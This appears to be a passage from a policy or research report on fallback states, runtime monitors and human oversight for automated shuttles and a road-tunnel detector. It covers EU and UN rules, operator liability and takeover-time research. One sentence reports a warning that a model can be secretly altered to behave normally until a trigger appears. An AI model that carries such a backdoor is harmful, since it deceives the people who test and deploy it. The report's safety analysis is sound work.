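| 23 km/h | 2.4 m/s² | 14.7 m | Yes | Yes |

The switch may come too late for a gentle stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead just as the scanner fails, braking at 2.4 m/s² would take 18.6 metres and the shuttle would hit them. Braking at 4.0 m/s² would stop it about two metres short, but standing passengers might fall.

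A better monitor would apply the rule before anything fails, using the distance that the shuttle's sensors could still cover after losing any one of them. In this example, d would be 15 metres even while every sensor was working, which would limit the shuttle to about 23 km/h. Every journey would take longer, but the shuttle could lose the scanner and still stop gently. Systems that don't need a person often have to run more slowly, and a transport company will notice the effect on its timetable long before it notices the benefit.

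### What EU law requires when nobody responds

Under Regulation 2022/1426, the vehicle cannot rely on a driver to take over while it is moving. Some approved vehicles have a driver's seat, but they may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill. When the vehicle reaches its operating limits, or a failure prevents it from performing the driving task, it must stop by itself. It should aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s² and stop "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road. A severe failure can justify harder braking. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, the vehicle must use whatever braking and steering performance remains.

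The regulation allows a safe response other than stopping when a fault does not significantly compromise performance, and its definition of a control strategy includes a temporary reduction in speed. The shuttle could therefore continue at 23 km/h without its scanner if the manufacturer showed that the shuttle still performed the whole driving task.

A remote supervisor is optional under these rules. The regulation refers to one only "where applicable to the ADS [automated driving system] safety concept", and that person may not drive the vehicle. Member states can still regulate how vehicles operate in traffic, so a shuttle approved without a supervisor may need one on German roads. In either case, passengers must be able to request a stop. The vehicle must record when it starts a safety stop and when it reaches the safe state, so investigators can check whether the design worked.

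These vehicles have so far been rare. Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. The European Commission's 2026 amendment lifted that limit first for automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself. This was a cautious start, since the maximum speed is 30 km/h and a stopped car in a car park is seldom a serious hazard. The car must go directly to its safe state if it detects misuse or damage to itself.

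### The UN rules and their status

United Nations vehicle rules also cover cars whose driver may stop watching the road but must take over on request. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations. An amendment in 2023 raised the maximum speed for these systems to 130 km/h, according to *UN R157* on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. The system must be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond properly to a takeover request. The car's screens must also suspend films and other distractions as soon as the request begins, according to the official summary reproduced by MarkLines.

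On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted much broader rules for automated driving in two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user" from those that do not. A system that needs one must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

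A system without a fallback user has no one to take over, so its ability to stop safely by itself matters even more. In April 2026 the engineers' association SAE objected to draft guidance suggesting that such a system could meet a lower standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed clarifying that systems with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe place and comply with traffic rules.

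The new rules do not yet bind manufacturers across the EU. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026), dated 8 July, put their expected entry into force about a month later. But the United Nations' official notice on Regulation No. 185 (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation will fail. Otherwise, it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

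Countries that belong to the relevant agreement are instead expected to start incorporating all or part of a global technical regulation into national law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains for the United States. A country that cannot do so must explain why in writing. For now, approval in the EU therefore rests mainly on the EU's own rules.

Some parts of the UN rules remain unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group listed remote assistance and improvements to the rules on switching the system off as later topics. GlobalAutoRegs also lists an October proposal by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council to change the switch-off rules. A vehicle that normally needs no fallback user would begin to hand over control only if its system detected that the user was available to drive. This precaution is sensible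 because a passenger who wants the automation to stop may be in no condition to steer.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American car industry group, supported adoption but objected more broadly that the draft set no measurable benchmark for matching "a competent and careful human driver". Fallback design has the same problem. A rule can require a vehicle to stop in the safest place, but unless somebody defines how to compare places, an authority will mostly be judging the manufacturer's own argument.

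### Bounded autonomy in critical infrastructure

Systems other than vehicles can also work this way. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose "bounded autonomy" for critical infrastructure in general, with a focus on robots, vehicles and other AI that acts physically. They consider neither full automation nor simple human override sufficient, and match four modes of oversight to the task, the risk, the time available and the consequences of error.

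| Mode | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it | How it could apply to the road tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Routine operation and physical stabilisation too fast for people | Close a lane when a vehicle stops |
| Human on the loop | Steady operation and predictive maintenance | Adjust signals while a controller watches |
| Human in the loop | Restoring or reconfiguring a service | Reopen the lane after confirmation |
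| Human in command | Crises and disaster recovery | Decide whether to close the whole tunnel for the night |

Even the fully automated mode has safety limits and fallback mechanisms that people set beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen's example is an electricity network that must balance loads within milliseconds, too quickly for any human to act. They expect infrastructure to use several modes at once or switch between them, and call for simulation training so that staff can cope with the change.

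Their advice for transport fits this scheme less well. For autonomous vehicles, drones and ships, they recommend a human on the loop in routine supervision, and a human in the loop or in command in emergencies. Taken literally, this means a shuttle would need a person's approval when it had the least time to wait. It makes more sense for the vehicle to brake by itself in the first seconds, as their own criterion for fast stabilisation suggests, and for people to decide afterwards how to evacuate passengers and restore the service.

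Sharma and Pursiainen base their proposed framework on earlier literature and standards, and they report no trial of it. They also give no thresholds for switching between modes. Deciding when to switch can be as important as choosing the modes, because a person or a system has to notice that routine operation has become a crisis.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a good default on a quiet street but can increase the danger elsewhere. In a tunnel fire, a stopped train leaves its passengers in the smoke. A shuttle that stops in a junction may block a tram or an ambulance. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and even a small drone that lands immediately may come down on a motorway.

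Defenders of the approach reply that the safe state does not have to be a stop. Railways already design passenger trains to keep running for some time with a fire on board, so that they can leave a tunnel. Some light aircraft have a system that can choose an airport and land if the pilot collapses. A traffic signal that falls back to a fixed timing plan is usually safer than one that goes dark.

Designers can also make the decision earlier. A shuttle should enter a tram crossing only if it could clear it even after losing a sensor. In terms of the switching rule, a position on the crossing belongs in R only if the fallback controller can drive the shuttle off it. This is a good answer, but the fallback controller now has to steer, perceive its surroundings and assess gaps in traffic. The more places it must handle, the less it resembles the simple controller that engineers could verify.

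The EU rules partly address the risk that a vehicle stops in a bad place. After a safety stop, a person on board or at a remote desk may ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, if it can do so safely. At that speed, moving 20 metres off a tram crossing would take 12 seconds, but the vehicle would first have to wait for someone to make the request, and the design was meant to avoid needing that human response.

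Some of these cases may go unreported under the UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April comment in which SAE noted that the text did not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached its safe state in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place. If a shuttle stopped on a level crossing and nothing hit it, the stop could appear in the statistics as a success. Manufacturers should report these stops because they are the best warning that a vehicle's safe state is wrongly defined.

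The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes the draft global regulation as requiring a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". It points out that emergency services do not arrive equally fast everywhere. After a minor scrape in a tunnel, a vehicle could be stuck in the path of traffic until somebody came.

### What a monitor can miss

The shuttle's rule works only if it uses the right stopping distance. On ice that allowed braking of just 1 m/s², a shuttle at 23 km/h would need almost 27 metres to stop instead of 14.7. A monitor that assumed dry asphalt would leave the AI in control with only 15 metres clear ahead. Checking for broken parts would not reveal the problem if all the sensors were working correctly.

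Sharma and Pursiainen write that AI can handle variation that its designers could represent in data, but that crises often involve events nobody modelled. In such an event, a system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They also warn that attackers can alter a model so that it appears normal until it encounters a particular trigger.

A monitor has an advantage over the AI it supervises because it can react to an event without identifying it. It can respond to the loss of a clear view whether the cause is fog, mud or a carnival float. A monitor with its own sensors and software can also detect when a manipulated driving model steers outside the permitted area. Proponents would add that a surprised human does not guarantee safety either, and Sharma and Pursiainen agree that stress and information overload impair people's decisions in a crisis.

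These replies work when the surprise changes something the monitor measures. They don't help with a washed-out road that looks like a puddle, or with a police officer's warning that the system can't interpret. A single event can also send a whole fleet into its safe state. During a power cut in San Francisco, driverless taxis blocked streets even though they may each have been working as designed.

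### Whether this design could satisfy Article 14

A fallback without any human role would not satisfy Article 14, however well it worked. The article requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, so a runtime monitor alone is not enough. The Act deals with automatic protection in Article 9, which puts safe design before other measures, and Article 15, which mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

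The question is mostly indirect for driverless shuttles, because vehicle law governs them and Article 16 does not apply, but it arises directly for the tunnel system. Suppose the provider built in a monitor that closed a lane and returned the signals to a fixed plan whenever a camera failed. The provider could then argue that Article 14 requires only oversight proportionate to the remaining risk, and that one controller with a stop control is enough. Sharma and Pursiainen support part of this argument, because they read the Act as allowing fully automated operation as long as people can oversee it.

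The argument could justify requiring fewer controllers or a slower response, but not removing the controller's screen, training material or power to reverse a closure. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" in paragraph 4 allows the measures to be adjusted, but it would be strange to read it as allowing all of them to be dropped.

In practice, systems need both approaches. A stop control is of little use without a safe state to enter, and a person can step in when that state turns out to be wrong for the situation, for example when the system has closed a lane that the fire brigade needs.

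An automatic safe state and human oversight may conflict over whether the controller can overrule the system. If a camera has failed and the automatic monitor keeps the lane closed, a controller could override it and reopen the lane while a stationary lorry is still there. The provider can resolve most of this conflict by requiring the controller to do more than confirm the reopening, for example by getting a picture from another camera or a report from somebody at the scene. The fire brigade needs a separate procedure, with a recorded override that lets emergency vehicles through while the lane stays closed to everyone else.

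## Whether the operator or the organisation should carry the duty

A controller who wrongly overrides a tunnel's automatic monitor breaches no personal duty under the AI Act, which binds only the provider and the deployer. The controller may still face dismissal, a claim for damages or a criminal trial, because licensing, employment, traffic and criminal law place duties on individuals. Scholars and professional groups disagree about how much responsibility the individual should carry.

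### Personal duties outside the AI Act

Air traffic controllers have some of the most extensive duties. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a controller as responsible for preventing collisions between aircraft and keeping traffic orderly. Regulation (EU) 2015/340 requires controllers to hold a licence with ratings for their particular kind of work and a valid medical certificate. Controllers who doubt that they can work safely must stop and tell their employer at once, and the employer must have a procedure for dealing with their absence. Without one, a tired controller would have to choose between working unsafely and leaving colleagues short-staffed.

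For train drivers, Directive 2007/59/EC divides the responsibility. A national authority issues the licence, which belongs to the driver, and the railway company issues a certificate for particular routes and types of train. Drivers who think a health problem makes them unfit must inform the company immediately. The company must monitor its drivers and act if it has doubts about their competence.

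Germany's Road Traffic Act defines the technical supervisor, who oversees a vehicle remotely, as a natural person and gives that person duties, such as deactivating the vehicle when it signals the need. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that somebody performs these tasks. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead makes licensed companies responsible for detecting and responding to problems during journeys without a responsible person on board. A remote supervisor in Britain would mainly have duties as the company's employee.

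The tunnel controller has no EU-wide licence, but does have duties under employment law. Directive 89/391/EEC, on safety at work, requires workers to take care of other people affected by their work, as far as possible and in line with their training and instructions. They must also report serious and immediate dangers. Under the directive, these duties do not affect the principle that the employer is responsible. If the road authority never taught the controller how low sun affects the cameras, it can hardly use the controller's duty of care to excuse that omission.

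### The case for putting the duty on the organisation

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. It finds that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore give faulty algorithms undeserved legitimacy. Agencies and suppliers can also shift accountability for an algorithm onto the staff who use it.

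Green would reverse the burden of proof in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the system. For the tunnel, the road authority would have to test whether its controllers catch the detector's mistakes, publish the results and get approval before buying the detector.

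Green's pessimism applies only partly to transport. Many government algorithms make predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and an official often cannot tell at the time whether the prediction is right. A controller with a clear camera picture can usually see whether a lorry is blocking the lane. But this also makes oversight in a tunnel easier to test, so a road authority has less excuse for not producing the evidence.

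In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise lawmakers who add a person to offset a machine's weaknesses without considering how the two will work together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Like Sterz and colleagues, they tie responsibility to a person's real ability to act, by which they mean the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A person without these can become a "liability sponge", Elish and Hwang's term for someone who absorbs blame without having had any real influence.

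American rules for train control systems are far more detailed than Article 14. Designers must give the train's operator adequate warning before action is necessary, explain what the automation has done and why, and make it easy to recover from errors. Displays may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can compare them with experience in service. If a provider assumes that a controller will respond to an alarm within ten seconds but the average in the logs is 25, the design clearly needs to change.

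Crootof and colleagues also want organisations to avoid forcing staff into impossible choices. In one of their examples, American doctors must consult an algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs. Its maker insists that the doctor decides, but a doctor who overrules a high-risk score may face prosecution for overprescribing. A tunnel controller would be in a similar position if the authority demanded a closure at the slightest doubt but also criticised every queue. McClune (2026) likewise complains in *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece on the AI Act, that systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them.

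### How blame reaches the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains how people can blame an operator for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish mentions the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, but develops the idea mainly through older accidents.

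The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 began when maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically and backup systems started, but a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water escape. Other valves, which should have let backup water through, had been left closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no indicator for their position and no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank. The instruments misled the operators into concluding that there was too much water, so they switched off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

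A newspaper headline two weeks later blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators' actions had made it worse, as Elish accepts. But managers had known about problems with the pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had given the operators a misleading display. An investigation that looked only at how the operators used the pump switches would have left those problems in place.

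### Institutional checks

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act does not closely match each party's duties to what that party controls. Only the provider has an express duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. But psychologists link the bias to fatigue, workload, training and the social environment as well as to the interface, and the deployer controls much of this. The paper therefore argues that the deployer's duty to supply competent and properly supported overseers should include making them aware of the bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes.

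They also caution against blaming individuals. One wrong approval rarely proves automation bias, because a person can make the same mistake for other reasons, and psychologists usually need many observations to establish a bias. They expect experts in court to examine the conditions of oversight instead, including the time stamps of decisions. If the records show that every controller on the night shift approves reopenings within two seconds, the authority's problem extends well beyond one careless employee.

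Laux has separately proposed "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Democracies use elections, courts and the separation of powers because they do not assume that officials will always be competent or honest. Laux would apply similar checks to the people who oversee AI, for example by having others review their decisions and by rotating auditors so that none becomes dependent on one client. The drawback of rotation is that a new auditor knows less about the system.

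*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) shows how such checks could work in air traffic control. It separates real-time oversight from a systemic layer and a compliance layer. Staff in the compliance layer use logs, incident reports and replay tools to check whether the organisation is following the rules, and can request changes to the software. Preventing a fault from recurring would then not depend only on the controller who missed it.

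### The case for personal responsibility

People who defend personal duties can accept all of this and still worry that if only the organisation answers for a mistake, the person on shift has less reason to look closely. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found some evidence for this in an experiment that Laux and Ruschemeier cite. People made fewer errors from automation bias when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance.

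However, a weekly meeting in which controllers explain some of their approvals might keep them attentive without any threat of prosecution. Fear of punishment can also distort decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that attempts to prevent over-reliance may lead people to reject correct outputs. A remote supervisor who risks prosecution for every missed pedestrian but faces no consequences for needless stops will stop buses too often, sometimes in dangerous places.

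The argument from professional authority is stronger. A licensed air traffic controller can resist a manager's pressure to handle more aircraft by pointing to a personal duty not to work unsafely, and so has more protection than an employee whose only duty is to follow instructions. For the same reason, the pilots' associations insist that accountability and control belong together. If a company took over all responsibility, it could reasonably ask for the final say as well.

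Licensing can also limit the loss of skill that worries the pilots, because it requires regular practice and assessment. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes the same problem in AI oversight generally. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists competencies from a regulated assessment framework, including resolving traffic conflicts and staying focused as traffic levels change. An examiner can therefore check a controller's attention before anything goes wrong, which is fairer and more useful than a court's judgement afterwards. But examiners only see a controller for a limited time, so a good result is weak evidence of how attentive the controller will be in the sixth hour of a quiet night shift.

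Aviation already combines personal duties with protection from unfair blame. Under Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, pilots and controllers must report certain safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. Employers may not punish them for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. This approach, known as "just culture", does not excuse gross negligence, and national criminal law still applies. Road traffic centres have no equivalent EU rule. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 statement by two groups that advise the European Commission, calls for incident reporting and learning from near misses in AI generally, but controllers are unlikely to report their own near misses if they could lose their job for doing so.

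### Meaningful human control

Both sides want responsibility to follow control, but pressing a button does not always amount to control in the relevant sense. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that such control requires two conditions. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but intended it to cover other systems, such as self-driving cars.

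The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold people responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone who has been secretly drugged, for example, may still move and speak deliberately but cannot respond properly to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines.

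Their **tracking** condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, both in situations that occurred and in those that could have. In one of their examples, an image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A good test record is therefore not enough if the system is responding to the wrong thing.

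The **tracing** condition requires that the system's conduct can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who properly understands the system and their own responsibility for it. That person need not be acting at the moment of the accident. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible for deciding to drink before driving. A pilot should likewise check before a flight that the collision-avoidance system will allow them to do what they ought to do. Responsibility for a later collision may trace back to the pilot if they could have checked but did not, or to a designer if the pilot did check but the designer had hidden a fault. Designers must therefore make such checks possible.

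The account leaves open whose reasons a system should track. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tried to resolve an ambiguity in it, and the debate has continued. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system can track immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to track more distant ones. It also discusses the view that the system must respond to the reasons that justify an action, which may differ from those that motivate the person in charge. This difference matters a great deal for a transport company under pressure to keep to its timetable.

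### Both conditions in the tunnel control room

Suppose the tunnel's detector passed its acceptance test with 200 stopped vehicles, but nearly all of them had their hazard lights on. The detector may have learned to recognise flashing lights. To check tracking, the provider should ask whether the detector would still raise an alarm for a stopped lorry with its hazard lights off, and stay silent for a moving van with its hazard lights on. The provider can't tell either from the 200 successes, so it needs to test those cases separately.

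The system also has to track the right people's reasons. If the provider reduced the detector's sensitivity because the controller wanted fewer false alarms, the system would serve the controller's immediate wish for a quiet shift, but not the road authority's policy that avoiding a collision matters more than avoiding a queue. The authority itself should set the acceptable balance between missed vehicles and false alarms in writing, and approve any change. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) also argues that meaningful control requires institutions as well as individuals to control a system's purpose, operating boundaries and review.

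The tracing condition requires the authority to be able to name someone who understands the detector's limits. The night controller may know how to close a lane but not how the provider trained the software. If the only engineer who knew this has left the company, the condition fails, however many people are in the control room. Directive 2004/54/EC already requires road tunnels longer than 500 metres on the trans-European network to have a safety officer who does not take instructions from the employer on safety matters. Training that officer in the detector's limits would be a sensible way to meet the condition in those tunnels, though the directive does not mention AI.

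The controller should still make a short check at the start of the shift, which could cover whether all cameras are working, the override responds in test mode and a colleague is available. A controller who skips this check without a good reason bears some responsibility if they later miss a lorry because a camera is dead. They are not responsible for the hazard-light problem, because no check at the desk could have revealed it.

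"At least one human" is a fairly weak requirement, because a company could name an engineer who understands every fault but has no budget to fix any of them. That engineer would be better informed but would still absorb liability for faults they could not fix. The authority should therefore name only people who can suspend the system or require a repair. The account's general wording does not guarantee this.

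### Civil and criminal liability

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. Injured people can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but they generally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. A court must presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once Article 14 applies, a tunnel system without a working override could well trigger this presumption.

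The directive also limits how far a provider can escape liability by blaming the controller. If a defect and somebody else's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. The provider of a faulty detector therefore cannot pay the victim less by arguing that the controller should have noticed. It also cannot exclude its liability to victims by contract, though its contract with the road authority may affect which of the two finally bears the cost. *Humans Outside the Loop* identifies such contracts as one way organisations distance themselves from the harm their AI causes, and proposes shifting liability from people in the loop to those outside it.

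National law still governs negligence claims, since the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025. In Germany, if a public employee running a tunnel makes a negligent mistake while performing official duties, the public authority normally pays the victim. It can recover the money from the employee only if the employee acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

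In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable even without fault. If an accident involves an autonomous driving function, the limit for deaths and injuries is €10 million, twice the normal amount. A remote driver is also liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. A technical supervisor is liable only if the victim proves fault, and the keeper must take out insurance that covers the supervisor. People who steer a vehicle remotely may therefore face quite different risks from those who only supervise it.

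Criminal liability is less predictable. In Germany, negligent killing can bring up to five years in prison. Only individuals can commit crimes there, although companies can face administrative fines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually depends on stricter conditions of knowledge, capacity and opportunity than civil liability. It should therefore be hard to convict an operator who had two seconds to act and a misleading screen. Prosecutors can also charge people other than the operator. After the mid-air collision near Überlingen in 2002, a Swiss court convicted four people at the air traffic control company Skyguide, including three managers.

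Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives individuals the most protection. While an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take control, is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. That person can lose the immunity by not taking over in time when asked. Companies commit an offence if they withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Much of the scheme still depends on secondary rules, and the government has aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

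| | Revised EU directive | German law | British law on automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally compensates the victim | Manufacturer of the defective product | Vehicle keeper and insurer, or the public authority for its employees | The vehicle's insurer, which can then claim from whoever was responsible |
| Position of the human operator | No liability under the directive | Depends on the role and on fault | Immunity for the user-in-charge while the vehicle drives itself |
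| Criminal liability | None | Individuals only | Offences for companies as well as individuals |

The British model is the fairest to the person in the vehicle because it defines when their responsibility begins and ends. It provides much less detail about employees who supervise vehicles remotely, and it does not cover tunnel or railway control rooms.

### Duties that each party can fairly carry

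The table assigns each duty to the party that can best perform it. "Law" includes rules that apply only from a later date.

| Party | Duty | Means needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Stop work when unfit | Relief staff and no penalty for stopping | Law for air traffic controllers; train drivers must report unfitness; proposal for a specific rule in road control rooms |
| Operator | Check the system before a shift | Test mode, a short checklist and time | Proposal, based on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
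| Operator | Respond to a danger they can recognise and affect | Power, information, judgment and time | Law for German technical supervisors in specified situations; general duty of care for others |
| Operator | Report faults and near misses | Protection from unfair punishment | Law in aviation; proposal for road traffic centres |
| Deployer | Assign competent overseers with authority and support | Training, staff and written powers | Law for high-risk road systems from December 2027 |
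| Deployer | Prove before purchase that oversight works | Trials with its own staff | Proposal by Green |
| Deployer | Have independent staff review patterns of error | Logs, replay tools and power to suspend the system | Proposal for AI; law requires an independent safety officer in some tunnels |
| Provider | Design the system for effective oversight | Tests with real controllers and a working override | Law for high-risk road systems from December 2027 |
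| Provider | Compare assumptions about human performance with experience | Response times and incident data from deployers | Proposal for a specific EU rule; law for some American train control systems |
| Provider | Compensate people whom a defect injures | Insurance or sufficient funds | Law, with the revised rules covering products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

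## Experiments on whether people notice faults and act in time

A duty to respond to danger is fair only if the person can notice the danger and act in time. Supporters of human decisions, supervision and automatic safe states all make assumptions about how often people do so, and experiments can test many of these assumptions.

The question goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, in which Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they cannot automate. Operators then have to check a machine that does the job better than they do, and take over when something has already gone wrong, with less practice than before. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants and relied on earlier studies, but researchers have since tested much of the argument on drivers, controllers and pilots.

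### The time condition

To prevent harm, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. All four steps must fit into the time the hazard allows:

detection + understanding + decision + action < time left to prevent the harm

Suppose a lorry stops in a road tunnel and a car is 300 metres behind it at 80 km/h. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a closed-lane sign and brakes at 4 m/s², the car needs about 95 metres to stop, so the sign has to change within 9.2 seconds. A controller might take 2 seconds to notice the alarm, 4 to understand the camera picture, 2 to decide and 1.5 to close the lane. That adds up to 9.5 seconds, which is 0.3 seconds too late.

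Bainbridge concluded that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. With slower failures, people can "buy time" with actions they have practised until they no longer have to think about them.

A person can also fail the condition by not noticing the problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which the person must recognise a wrong output. It treats error detection as more demanding. Most experiments with automated cars test a handover, usually with a warning, so they tend to measure the easier task.

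### Takeover times in cars

Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to resume control after a warning or a critical event, across the 129 experiments reviewed in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). Averages for the 520 test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how much time drivers think they have, as well as on how quickly they can respond.

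Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time. People were one second faster on their second takeover in the same experiment. Most of the experiments tested each person more than once, so a driver who gets the first request after months of uneventful trips may well be slower than the overall average.

Average takeover times also obscure the drivers most likely to crash. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a presentation of the same analysis, notes that collisions are outliers among takeover times and that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. For example, a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and steers into the next lane without looking counts as fast.

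*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give its driver to take over. Researchers have often used seven seconds, but in some of the studies this left drivers with a poor grasp of the situation. The suggested times ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, they were about six seconds longer than the 2.65 seconds that people needed to make their first deliberate movement, because that movement only begins the manoeuvre. If the warning comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

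Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver needs to take over and add a buffer. This makes sense, but the car can give only as much warning as its sensors allow. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars warned their drivers only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. A driver who relied on that warning could not respond in time, however well trained. Results like these are the best support for systems that can reach a safe state by themselves.

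Drivers who are watching the road sometimes act before they get a warning. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars that steer and brake but require constant supervision. It examines 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was only staying in lane or following another car. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off.

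This is encouraging for supervision, although the dataset contains only cases in which somebody did take over, so it cannot show how often drivers missed a problem. The data also show that a takeover achieves little in its first moments. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. The gap was already shrinking and braking takes time to work, so this does not mean the drivers made things worse. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Automatic emergency braking should therefore stay active throughout a takeover.

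### Loss of vigilance

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a simulated radar-type display for rare signals. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* recounts that their detection declined markedly within the first 30 minutes. Bainbridge concluded from this research that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

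"Cannot" is a little strong, since people in Mackworth's best-known test still caught roughly three-quarters of the signals in the second half-hour. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, notes that the decline does not always appear, and that both very high and very low demands can make performance worse. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) nevertheless call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though researchers still disagree about its cause.

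Air traffic controllers are also prone to lapses in attention. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies, 22 of which tested professional controllers. Workload, time at the desk, time of day and passivity caused by automation all affected attention, and each influenced the others. Controllers disengage when they have too little to do and miss details when they have too much, but current monitoring equipment cannot reliably distinguish the two. A deployer that uses a camera or headset to detect inattention may therefore give more work to a controller who is already overloaded.

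Logs also do not record lapses of attention. If a tunnel controller fails to respond to a stopped lorry, the log may show when the alarm sounded, but not whether the controller was looking at the screen, thinking about something else or misreading the picture. Making people write down readings does not help much either because, as Bainbridge observed, they can do so without noticing what the numbers are.

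### Oversight as signal detection

To judge an overseer fairly, one has to know both how often they catch the system's errors and how often they object when it is right, since a controller who objects to everything will catch every error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore apply signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people find a signal among distractions.

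An overseer can object to a wrong output (a hit) or let it pass (a miss), and can object to a correct output (a false alarm) or accept it. The theory uses the rates of hits and false alarms to separate two properties. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

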